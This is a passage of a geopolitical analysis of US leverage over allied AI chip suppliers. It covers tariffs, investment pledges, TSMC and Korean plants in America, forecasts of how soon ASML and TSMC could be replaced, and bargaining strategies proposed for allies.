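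An allied government therefore cannot fairly complain that it has supplied American AI for nothing, but these payments are for chips and machines. The government receives no separate payment for its own contributions, such as refusing Chinese customers, and no claim on what AI might earn later. If AI made the allied inputs unnecessary in 2035, the taxes would stop, and the government would have only what it had saved or invested.

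It is harder to say when allies receive military protection. American forces in Japan and South Korea deter attacks every day, so those countries already receive part of the benefit. The rest depends on what an American president decides in a war. The United States has had no formal commitment to defend Taiwan since their mutual defence treaty ended in 1980.

### The investment pledges

Since 2025 the United States has also asked three of the four states for money. President Trump announced high "reciprocal" tariffs on most trading partners and then offered lower rates to those that promised to invest.

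| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge | $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees | $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding | $550 billion |
| Who chooses the projects | The companies | The US president | The US president |
| Who gets the profits | The companies | Equal shares at first, then 90% to the United States | Equal shares at first, then 90% to the United States |
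| General tariff ceiling | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Japan signed an investment memorandum with the United States in September 2025, and South Korea signed a similar one that November. Under each, a committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends projects to the president after consulting the ally. The two governments split a project's income equally until payments reach an amount based on the principal and interest. After that, the ally that financed the project receives 10% of the income, though an ordinary investor would expect most of it. The US government says it is also giving the ally access to its market.

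Japan can refuse to fund a project, but the United States can then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. South Korea negotiated somewhat better protection, including a limit of $20 billion a year on its cash payments. The first Japanese project is a $33 billion gas power plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, according to the Department of Commerce's *Fact sheets*. Its official name includes "Powered Land", a term developers use for data-centre sites with an electricity supply, so Japan may be financing American AI infrastructure as well as supplying the tools to make its chips. A tenth of the later profits from such projects is the closest any of these agreements comes to a share of future AI wealth, although the projects are power plants and factories rather than AI companies.

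Taiwan kept more control. Its companies decide where to build, and the government's guarantees will come in five stages, starting with a $1.25 billion fund, according to 聯合新聞網's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看* (2026). The agreement's text was not public when Washington announced it in January 2026, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026). The official summary, the Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, contains no American commitment on defence or access to AI models.

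Taiwan's main reward is favourable treatment under future chip tariffs. A company building a US plant may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of these tariffs during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is finished. If TSMC builds a plant for 10,000 wafers a month, for example, it can import 25,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free during construction and 15,000 afterwards, when the plant supplies the other 10,000.

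A company that used its whole quota would therefore make 40% of its duty-free American supply in the United States. To go back to importing 25,000, it would have to start another plant. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has also given 40% as a target for moving Taiwan's chip supply chain, though he was talking about the entire chain and the match may be a coincidence. Arbiterz's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Pact Unlocks $250 Billion Investment to Expand American Chip Manufacturing* lists the 40% among the deal's aims too. The official summary does not include the figure, and Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has called moving that much of the supply chain impossible.

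This reward protects Taiwan from a tariff that the United States has mostly not imposed yet. In January 2026 Trump invoked Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security, against imported chips and chipmaking equipment, and told officials to negotiate with foreign suppliers (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, 2026). The resulting 25% tariff covers few products and exempts chips for American data centres (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). Lutnick said in September that a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*), but Washington had not announced it by late November.

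### How the terms changed after signing

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had promised large sums to reduce. None of the three seems to have withdrawn its pledge. They had good reason to be careful, because Washington quickly found other legal grounds for tariffs. It charged a temporary 10% tariff on all imports until July, then imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on the three allies and many other economies for not keeping out goods made with forced labour, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*.

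On 25 November the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, this time over excess industrial capacity. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the EU would pay no more than 15% in total. Singapore, which has signed both Pax Silica declarations, would pay 20%, and Vietnam 35%. The trade agreements may therefore have kept some value after the court ruling. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that the proposal also exempts chips and most chipmaking equipment, including ASML's machines. A final decision is due by 11 March 2027.

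South Korea's tariff ceiling is the least secure. In January 2026 Trump announced that he would raise tariffs on South Korea back to 25% because its parliament had not yet approved the deal. The November report kept the 15% rate but allowed for 25% if USTR finds Korea's commitments unsatisfactory. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*, the report's main complaint about chips was that state support for new Korean memory plants could cause a glut and that it increases American dependence. That complaint is odd during a shortage, unless the aim is to have the plants built in America. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, describes the threat as pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix to build there.

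Korea had already pledged $350 billion to get the 15% tariff rate, and Washington is now threatening to raise that rate to get more. This comes close to hold-up, but the higher rate has not taken effect, and officials in Seoul have said they will not abruptly change policy. Because payments are limited to $20 billion a year, Korea has not yet paid most of the cash and could still withhold it.

Solidigm, a subsidiary of South Korea's SK Hynix, recently dropped plans to spend about $45 billion on two flash-memory plants in New York after struggling to get American approval to ship equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. The company may have had other reasons to cancel, but the case shows that a planned investment can give an ally leverage that a finished plant would not, because the money can still be withheld.

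Taiwan is also holding back the agreements, which its cabinet will send to parliament only after Washington has settled the final tariff rate. In June, Taiwan asked the United States to settle the duty-free quotas before imposing any chip tariff, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). Cheng said that until the quotas were settled, the later the tariff came the better.

### The plants in Arizona, Texas and Indiana

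TSMC is moving the most production. In July 2026 it raised its planned American investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, for 12 chipmaking and packaging plants, according to NIST (2026), a US government agency. American officials attributed the increase to the January agreement, while TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed it to demand from American customers. Both could be true. $165 billion of the plan predates the agreement, but customers are more likely to want American production when they face tariffs on imports.

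The share of advanced production that will move to the United States depends on what counts as advanced. Wei said in April 2025 that Arizona would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once the plants then planned were complete. In January 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, put the US share of a wider group, which also includes 3- and 5-nanometre chips, at 15% by 2030 and 20% by 2036. The July expansion could raise both estimates, unless TSMC, which has about 20 plants under construction worldwide, builds just as fast in Taiwan.

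Samsung plans to start mass production in Taylor, Texas, in 2027, making chips for Tesla. SK Hynix's $4 billion packaging plant in Indiana should begin mass-producing HBM in the second half of 2029, but the company will still make the individual memory chips in South Korea. So the two Korean companies will move very little of their memory production to America this decade.

Moving abroad also costs the companies money. TSMC's overseas plants lowered its gross margin, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Management has previously estimated the effect at two to three percentage points in the early years, which would be about $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion on third-quarter revenue.

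Hosting these plants gives Washington several powers over them. Chips made there are American exports, so the government can block a sale without relying on the foreign direct product rule. In an emergency, the Defense Production Act lets the president make a factory fill government orders before those of other customers. Companies that took American chip subsidies, including all three of these, also accepted ten-year limits on expanding advanced production in China.

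The United States also controls who may enter to build and run the plants. In September 2025, immigration officers detained about 300 South Korean workers at a battery factory under construction in Georgia. Taiwan is now negotiating special visa arrangements for its engineers.

### Taiwan's argument over its "silicon shield"

Many Taiwanese believe that their chip factories help protect them, because China would hesitate to attack a country whose chips it needs and the United States would be more likely to defend it. This idea is often called the silicon shield. When TSMC announced its second large American investment in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of giving the company away as a protection fee. His critics could answer that refusing might have brought tariffs and American resentment without making anyone more willing to fight for Taiwan.

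The government's best argument is that if 80% of advanced production is still in Taiwan in 2036, losing it would be a disaster for American technology companies. TSMC also keeps its main research centres in Taiwan, and the government does not let it take its newest process abroad first. A reported plan for another TSMC plant, a $22.6 billion project in Texas, came up at a press conference in November. Cheng replied that companies plan their own investments and that the government's job is to get them good terms, according to 聯合新聞網's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*.

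The critics have a better argument about the direction of change. TSMC's planned investment in the United States grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in 2025 and $265 billion in 2026. No single step was large enough to end American dependence, and in Powell's model a weakening state can concede most of its power through steps like these without a fight. The armed forces and a few essential services also need far fewer chips than the whole economy, so factories in Arizona might be able to supply them long before they could supply every data centre. A president deciding whether to risk a war might care most about those users.

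Both sides may overrate how much Taiwan's chip industry protects it. The United States was arming Taiwan before TSMC existed, and China's claim to the island has nothing to do with chips. If the industry does offer protection, the new plants probably weaken that protection slowly, or faster if AI helps American firms run factories without Taiwanese engineers. Taiwan would then be giving up some of its protection in return for tariff relief that Washington can change within months.

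The table lists what each of the four states contributes, what it already receives, and what still depends on later American decisions. The Netherlands has no investment agreement of its own because the EU negotiates its trade terms.

| State | Contribution | Immediate return | Deferred return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | EUV and DUV machines; limits on sales to China | ASML's profits, with taxes and jobs; a 15% tariff ceiling through the EU | Frontier AI access; a say in future export controls; American help under NATO in a war |
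| Japan | Materials and factory tools; limits on sales to China; $550 billion for American projects | Company profits, taxes and jobs; a 15% tariff ceiling; deterrence by US forces | Frontier AI access; half the early income from projects and 10% later; American help in a war |
| South Korea | Most of the world's HBM; plants in Texas and Indiana; $350 billion for American projects | Record memory profits, taxes and jobs; a 15% tariff ceiling, under threat; deterrence by US forces | Frontier AI access; half the early income from projects and 10% later; terms under future chip tariffs; American help in a war |
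| Taiwan | Most AI processors; plants in Arizona; $250 billion of company investment and as much again in guarantees | TSMC's profits, taxes and jobs; growth above 12%; a 15% tariff ceiling; American arms sales | Frontier AI access, without having signed Pax Silica; duty-free chip quotas; American help in a war, which no treaty now promises |

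## Technical evidence and forecasts on replacing foreign suppliers

The allies would collect most of their deferred benefits in the 2030s, if they get them at all. Their bargaining power will then depend on whether the United States still needs what they supply. American companies are trying to make more of their own chips, memory and lithography equipment, and AI may speed this up. Forecasts of how long this will take range from a few years to two decades.

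### The steps in replacing a supplier

A country that wants to replace a company like ASML or TSMC has to do several kinds of work, and in each, AI speeds up the thinking much more than the physical tasks.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes physical time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Theory, simulation, analysis of results | Experiments on real equipment |
| Machine and chip design | Layout, software, checking for errors | Building and testing each prototype |
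| Precision parts | Part design, control software | Months of work on each set of mirrors |
| Factory construction | Planning, ordering, scheduling | Three to five years of building and installation |
| Process tuning | Choosing settings, finding defects | About three months for a wafer to pass through the factory |
| Trained staff | Instruction, diagnosis of faults | A year or more of practice |

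ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with the technology came out only in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). A second company would know that EUV works, and AI could help it choose between designs, but the company would still have to build each prototype and find its faults.

If replacing a supplier takes ten years, with four for thinking and design and six for building and testing, AI that does the first part ten times faster only cuts the total to 6.4 years. To get below six, AI would have to reduce the number of tests, or robots would have to speed up the building. A rich country can also save time by doing several steps at once. For example, it could build a factory before the machines for it are ready, though it would waste a lot of money if the machines failed.

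AI is already useful in chip design. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve system proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit for one of the company's AI processors, and Google adopted it. Such improvements do little to reduce dependence on allies, because American firms already do most of the design. Better designs would reduce it more if they let chipmakers use older machines. Huawei is trying to do this with a technique it calls Logic Folding, which shortens the paths that signals travel inside a chip. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). That is only a company target, and a dense chip can still be expensive or use too much power.

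Precision parts depend less on computing. Reuters reports that the mirrors in an EUV machine take months to produce. The machine has more than 100,000 components (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*), and a delay in one important component can hold up all the others.

A leading-edge chip factory also takes three to five years to build and costs $20 billion to $40 billion, according to *The Silicon Leash*, an essay on dnhkng's personal blog. That timeline fits TSMC's first Arizona plant, where construction began in 2021 and volume production began in late 2024.

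Once a factory is running, its engineers have to adjust hundreds of steps until most of the chips work. If they need twelve complete rounds of trial and error at three months each, this takes three years. AI that picked better experiments might halve the number of rounds, but each round would still take three months. Real factories save some time by testing parts of the process separately.

Better inspection can also reduce the waiting by finding defects before a wafer is finished. Invisix, an Eindhoven company that grew out of research at ASML, combines soft X-rays with machine learning to image a chip's structure in three dimensions. It raised €20 million in June 2026 but had not yet built its first production system, according to IO+'s *ASML spin-off raises €20 million for chip inspection* (2026). Invisix is Dutch, so this use of AI might make American factories more dependent on the Netherlands.

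Much of what experienced engineers know about a factory is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. dnhkng reports that in 2025 more than 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips worked, compared with about half of Samsung's, although both companies use ASML's machines. Chipmakers rarely publish these figures, called yields, so the estimates are uncertain. A factory with a 50% yield has to process 1.8 times as many wafers as one with a 90% yield to get the same number of working chips. The United States could afford that for its most important chips, but it would need more lithography machines, so replacing TSMC this way would make it more dependent on ASML.

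TSMC trained American engineers in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months before they worked in Arizona, according to the same essay. AI could shorten this training by answering questions and suggesting what has gone wrong with a machine. Robots already carry wafers around modern factories, but technicians still do most of the repairs. A robot that could do these repairs would remove much of the training problem.

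### American attempts to do without the incumbents

Terafab, a Texas factory planned by Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX, is the most ambitious American project. It would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. Construction of a $16.8 billion first phase had started by October 2026, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports that SpaceX told the county it would invest $55 billion, and possibly up to $119 billion.

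If Terafab works, it will reduce American dependence on TSMC, but it will also need many machines from allied countries. The project is licensing the 14A manufacturing process from Intel, the largest American chipmaker. It has reportedly begun ordering tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron, as well as from the American firms Lam Research and KLA (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít*, 2026). TSMC will not license its own technology to the project, but it might help build and maintain the factory in return for some of its capacity. Musk insists that his own companies will run the factory.

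Terafab also needs experienced engineers. Tesla has advertised in Taiwan for engineers with at least five years' experience of advanced processes, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026). Terafab's products will include chips for Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots, and its first phase should create at least 3,000 jobs.

The United States is relying mainly on Micron to replace foreign memory suppliers. In December 2025, the company expected its new Idaho factory to produce its first wafers in mid-2027 and its New York site to start supplying memory around 2030. It also plans to package HBM in the United States. Micron has 18% of the HBM market, so it would have to increase its output more than fivefold to replace the Korean companies, even if demand stopped growing. Its new factories will also use ASML's machines.

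American lithography companies are further from replacing foreign suppliers. xLight, a Californian start-up, wants to make a brighter light source for EUV machines. ASML's current source fires lasers at droplets of molten tin. xLight would instead use a particle accelerator to send fast electrons past rows of magnets, which make the electrons give off light. The equipment would fill a building about 100 metres by 50 metres beside the factory, according to Jacobs in *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*.

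In June 2026 the US government finalised a $150 million award to xLight for a prototype in Albany, New York (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*). The company was also trying to raise $350 million from investors (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*). It aims to have a prototype that can connect to a production line by 2028.

xLight would not free the United States from ASML, because it plans to sell its light source to ASML. The existing source comes from San Diego, so one American part would replace another, and the mirrors and the rest of the machine would still come from Europe. Success could reduce the number of machines that American factories need, however. Pat Gelsinger, xLight's executive chairman, expects each machine to process 30% to 40% more wafers. At 35%, three machines would do the work of four. ASML is pursuing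 a similar gain by itself, and aims to go from about 220 wafers an hour to 330 by 2030, according to 陳, in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*.

Substrate, another American start-up, wants to replace ASML's machines. It uses X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, and says it has printed features 12 nanometres wide with a tool that would cost $50 million, about a tenth the price of ASML's newest model. It plans to put the tools in its own American factories and compete with TSMC. Today's resists, masks and optics do not work with X-rays, so Substrate must develop new ones. 莊, in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, cites experts who expect this to take at least five more years. Howells (2026), in *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?*, thinks high-volume production could be a decade or more away. A third company,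 Inversion Semiconductor, is also working on X-ray lithography, according to Li (2026), in *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*.

Public laboratories are helping too. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Backs Pilot on Chip Lithography & Metrology Research* describes a programme that gives companies easier access to X-ray and EUV equipment at two national laboratories. According to *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026), a research centre in Albany ran its first wafers through an advanced lithography machine in November 2026 but still had to finish qualifying the machine before companies could test new materials on it.

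### China's EUV prototype

China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, so its efforts to build one are a useful test of replacing foreign suppliers under pressure. Engineers in a Shenzhen laboratory completed a prototype in early 2025, about six years after the government began a drive for chip self-sufficiency. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It nearly fills a factory floor and is many times larger than ASML's machines.

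The team relied heavily on former ASML employees, and Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The project also took parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while cameras recorded their work.

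The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the team could not obtain optics like those Zeiss makes. China seems to have the same problem with the older DUV generation. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the flagship Chinese machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

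China has made more progress with the light source. In October 2026 a Chinese company displayed a prototype EUV source and said that 90% of it was domestic, according to 세계일보's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?*. China was still far behind ASML that month, according to Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026).

Forecasts for China differ partly because they refer to different achievements. The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues used ASML's history to estimate that China would produce EUV machines on a commercial scale in the late 2030s. If China took as long as ASML to get from a prototype to commercial chips, it would finish in 2043, so Low and colleagues already assume that a follower can move faster.

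According to Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026), the head of Zeiss says China is about 15 years behind in EUV. According to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says Chinese chip technology is 10 to 15 years behind because it lacks EUV. Both men know the technology well, but they also have investors to reassure. China could also catch up in less time than these estimates suggest, since it can copy solutions that ASML had to discover.

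The think tank ORF Middle East sees the prototype as a sign that export controls can speed up self-reliance. China's recruitment drive began in 2019, the year the Dutch licence lapsed, which fits that view. But China wanted its own chip industry long before then, so the controls probably added urgency to an existing policy.

The United States would have some advantages over China in replacing ASML. It already makes the light source, and it could hire ASML's engineers openly. But it would have the same difficulty as China with mirrors if Germany refused to supply them. It has much less reason to hurry while ASML keeps delivering, and American companies would have to spend billions on a machine that might be worse than the one they can buy.

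A partial substitute could arrive much sooner. Chinese factories had about 343 immersion DUV machines by early 2026, according to 세계일보. These machines can make some advanced chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times, but at higher cost and with lower yields. American factories could do the same in an emergency. In the chip example, an alternative worth only 40 cut the supplier's price from 50 to 30.

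### A handful of years or more than a decade

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and colleagues (2025) think allied suppliers could only delay a superpower's AI programme. They name Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that could deny it essential resources, but expect superpowers to develop domestic supply chains "in a handful of years". Their paper focuses on rapid AI progress, in which AI does most of the work of improving AI and each advance makes the next one easier.

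This forecast deserves to be taken seriously, partly because a government that saw AI as decisive for its security might spend far more than any chip company and could accept low yields and wasted equipment. After Japan cut off most of the world's natural rubber in 1942, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry that met most of its needs within about three years. If AI could also direct robots that build factories and more robots, replacement might be even faster. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber in 1942, and chip factories in 2026 do not have such robots.

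dnhkng argues that even an AI far more capable than humans would depend on the existing supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years, because it could not shorten construction or extract tacit knowledge from people who refused to help. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) adds that ASML, TSMC and Samsung improve in response to one another. A newcomer therefore has to catch up with an industry that keeps moving. Chatham House goes further and considers full self-sufficiency in AI impossible even for the superpowers.

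These arguments apply most strongly to a country whose suppliers have stopped cooperating. The United States still has its suppliers' cooperation, and TSMC is teaching American engineers some of its tacit knowledge in Arizona. The United States also does not need full self-sufficiency to gain bargaining power, since even a partial substitute reduces what suppliers can demand.

The historical evidence also comes from a period when AI could not help much. A chip factory's machines record temperatures, pressures and defects, and an AI trained on those records might learn much of what an experienced engineer knows. If so, tacit knowledge would protect suppliers for less time than it has in the past. But TSMC controls its factories' records, so an American rival would have to obtain them or run its own factories long enough to collect similar ones.

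Growing demand could make ASML's EUV machines scarcer. The company delivered 44 in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, according to 凤凰网. It had planned capacity for 110 a year by 2028 and may add about a dozen more, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, but ASML still expects to fall short of demand. The first phase of its new Eindhoven site will not open until 2029. Terafab's timetable therefore depends partly on how many machines ASML allocates to it.

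A supplier can earn more even while the leader is finding substitutes. Suppose AI raises the value of the plant's output from 100 to 300, while the value of the leader's alternative rises from 0 to 150. The gain from dealing with each other rises from 100 to 150, and the supplier's half rises from 50 to 75, so the leader pays a higher price. If demand later stops growing while the alternative keeps improving, the price will fall.

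On this evidence, the United States could plausibly make most of its essential processors and much of its memory at home in the early 2030s, with machines from allies. Replacing ASML seems likely to take at least a decade. That estimate would be too long if AI learned to run physical experiments much more efficiently, or if robots became good enough to build and maintain chip factories. A supplier of lithography machines therefore has more time before it can be replaced than a supplier of chips, though neither can be sure how long it has.

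### What the leader would lose if deliveries stopped

If an ally stopped delivering chips, American companies would lose the new ones that arrive each year but keep those they already own.

Suppose the leader has computing power *K* and plans to have *gK* a year later. If all deliveries stop, it still has *K*, which is 1/*g* of the planned total. That is a third of the total at *g* = 3 and about 77% at *g* = 1.3. If a share *d* of its chips also wears out during the year, it ends with (1 − *d*)/*g* of the planned total.

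| Planned growth per year (*g*) | Share of plan after one year | The same, if 10% of chips wear out | Share of plan after two years, without wear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 77% | 69% | 59% |
| 1.6 | 63% | 56% | 39% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 11% |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, and each chip's performance improved by about the same factor. Growth in the leading systems is only a rough guide to growth in total AI computing power. The AI Futures Project, whose April 2025 forecast is a basis for Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, expected that total to grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. If the leading AI power planned to grow at these rates, a complete one-year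 stoppage would leave it with 40% to 44% of the computing power it had planned to have by the end of that year.

Wear has a limited effect on the result. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in processors and their memory interrupted one 54-day training run 220 times, on a system with 16,384 Nvidia processors. At that rate, about 9% of the processors would fail in a year if each interruption destroyed one. The true figure was probably lower, because many such faults are temporary. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes that AI chips lose their value quickly, but this is partly because better ones replace them. During a stoppage, no better ones would arrive, so companies would keep the old chips longer.

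If American factories could supply 30% of the new computing power without allied help, the leader would reach 58% of its plan at *g* = 2.5 instead of 40%. New factories in Texas or Idaho can therefore weaken an ally's threat to withhold supplies well before they can replace the ally completely.

The leader's AI would also keep improving, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest estimate, a company with no new chips could, after one year, train a model that would previously have needed three times as many chips. It would still be behind its own plan, because it had expected to have more chips as well as better methods.

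A stoppage would hurt the United States most in its competition with China. In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, the United States had about 75% of computing power and China 15%. If American computing power stayed constant and China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in less than two years. At 1.6-fold growth, it would take almost three and a half. But the allies would have little wish to help China overtake the United States, so they would find it hard to make the threat of a stoppage believable.

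The effect also depends on which part of the supply chain stops. New processors would soon stop arriving if TSMC stopped, but a stoppage at ASML would hamper only the expansion of chip factories, because existing ones would continue making chips. Suppose the leader has computing power of 1 and plans to reach 2.5 after one year and 6.25 after two, adding 1.5 in the first year and 3.75 in the second. Without new lithography machines, it might add 1.5 in both years and finish with 4, or 64% of its plan. If it received no chips at all, it would stay at 1, or 16% of its plan.

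ASML's servicing of EUV machines may give the Netherlands more short-term leverage than its sales of new ones. ASML had delivered very roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, so the 65 it expects to deliver in 2026 would add only about a fifth to the stock. If ASML also withheld maintenance and spare parts, the existing machines would gradually stop working, whereas an Nvidia processor already in an American data centre needs nothing further from TSMC.

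The allies can disrupt American AI most while the stock of chips is growing quickly. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main limit on growth, since at the recent rate the largest system would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. If companies cannot power more chips, the growth rate *g* will fall and a stoppage will harm them less, even if no American company can make lithography machines.

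### Signs that dependence is falling

The most important sign that ASML's lithography machines can be replaced would be a factory selling advanced chips in large numbers without them. The first useful evidence could come in 2028, when xLight hopes to have its prototype and China's government wants its own prototype to produce working chips. Of the two, only a success in China would show that a determined state can replace ASML's machines, because xLight's light source needs the rest of the machine.

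If a factory in Arizona or Texas introduced a new process and reached Taiwanese yields without engineers from Taiwan, that would be evidence that the United States could replace foreign chip production. The time this took would also help show which forecast was right. If AI cut it from years to months, the case that foreign suppliers are safe for a decade would become much weaker. In memory, the equivalent would be Nvidia approving HBM that Micron had both made and packaged in the United States, followed by orders large enough to reduce the Korean companies' share.

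Order books can also indicate whether buyers are replacing foreign suppliers. ASML's finance chief said the deposits the company was asking for in 2026 were "enough to hurt" if a customer cancelled. If waiting times and deposits shrank while spending on AI kept rising, buyers would probably have found an alternative. If spending fell too, the change might only mean that the AI boom was over.

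## Strategies proposed for allies to keep their bargaining power

The United States may need foreign processors and memory much less by the early 2030s, so allied suppliers have a few years to turn their current leverage into lasting bargaining power. Several writers have proposed ways to do this without American consent. Most of these proposals are for "middle powers", meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China. These include Britain, France and Canada, which have less to bargain with than the four suppliers.

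An ally can strengthen its position by improving its outside option or by increasing what the leader would lose from a refusal. In the chip example with no American alternative, a rival buyer offering 20 would raise the supplier's price from 50 to 60. The price would also rise to 60 if the plant's output became worth 120 to the leader instead of 100, because the leader would lose more from a refusal. Some proposals do neither and only use existing leverage sooner. This can be sensible if AI is about to weaken that leverage anyway, as long as the ally gets something the leader cannot take back.

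### Trading chips for access, with China as the alternative

Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes the plan that relies most on competition from China. Davidson thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but that China could still get there first. While the contest is open, the United States needs its allies' chips and diplomatic support. Davidson proposes that, in return, allies insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

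If Washington refuses, Davidson wants the allies to be ready to side with China, which ultimately means threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China rather than to the United States. He accepts that few politicians would consider this today, but expects that to change as governments recognise the military importance of AI. As milder steps, he suggests that allies could use American AI so widely that AI companies would lose a lot by cutting them off, or buy large stakes in those companies in return for guaranteed access.

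A credible Chinese buyer would give the ally a better fallback if talks with the leader failed. It would also make refusing a deal more harmful to the leader, because the ally would then sell to the leader's main rival. Suppose a deal between the ally and the leader is worth 100 in total, the Chinese buyer offers 20, and a sale to that buyer would harm the leader by 30. If the ally and the leader split the gain from agreeing evenly, the ally gets 75, compared with 60 if the sale did the leader no harm.

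The threat to sell to China is hard to believe and dangerous to carry out. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan want American protection partly because of China, and Taiwan would strengthen the state that claims its territory. Washington could also use the foreign direct product rule against many of the sales, and retaliate before any machine reached a Chinese factory. One commenter on Davidson's plan feared that encouraging allies to play both sides would cause chaos when advanced AI was already hard enough to manage.

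China's best downloadable models are close to the frontier and cost little to obtain, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out. An ally that keeps the ability to run them has some protection against losing American AI. This seems more practical than selling China restricted machines.

In a later version of the plan, Davidson also suggests that allies' control over computing hardware will matter more after a "software-only intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself on existing chips. Stopping chip deliveries would do little during this period, but further growth would eventually require more hardware. Allies' leverage could therefore fall and then recover, unless the leader had by then used its better AI to replace the suppliers.

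### Pooling chokepoints

Ward-Jackson (2026), in *The Future's Not Set*, accepts that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no leverage, because the United States is stronger in defence, finance and trade. He proposes that allies combine their chokepoints and bargain jointly for frontier AI access. He takes the outline of this proposal from Judith Dada's Economist article, which lists Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise.

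Suppliers that pool their bargaining power can end up with less than if they bargained separately. Suppose Dutch machines, Taiwanese processors and Korean memory are each essential to a joint gain of 100. If the three suppliers and the leader bargain separately and split the gain evenly, as in Hart and Moore's yacht example, each gets 25, so the suppliers get 75 in total. If the suppliers bargain as one party and split the gain evenly with the leader, they get only 50. Pooling raises the price more reliably when the members sell substitutes. SK Hynix and Samsung, for example, would do better if the leader could not bargain with each by threatening to buy from the other.

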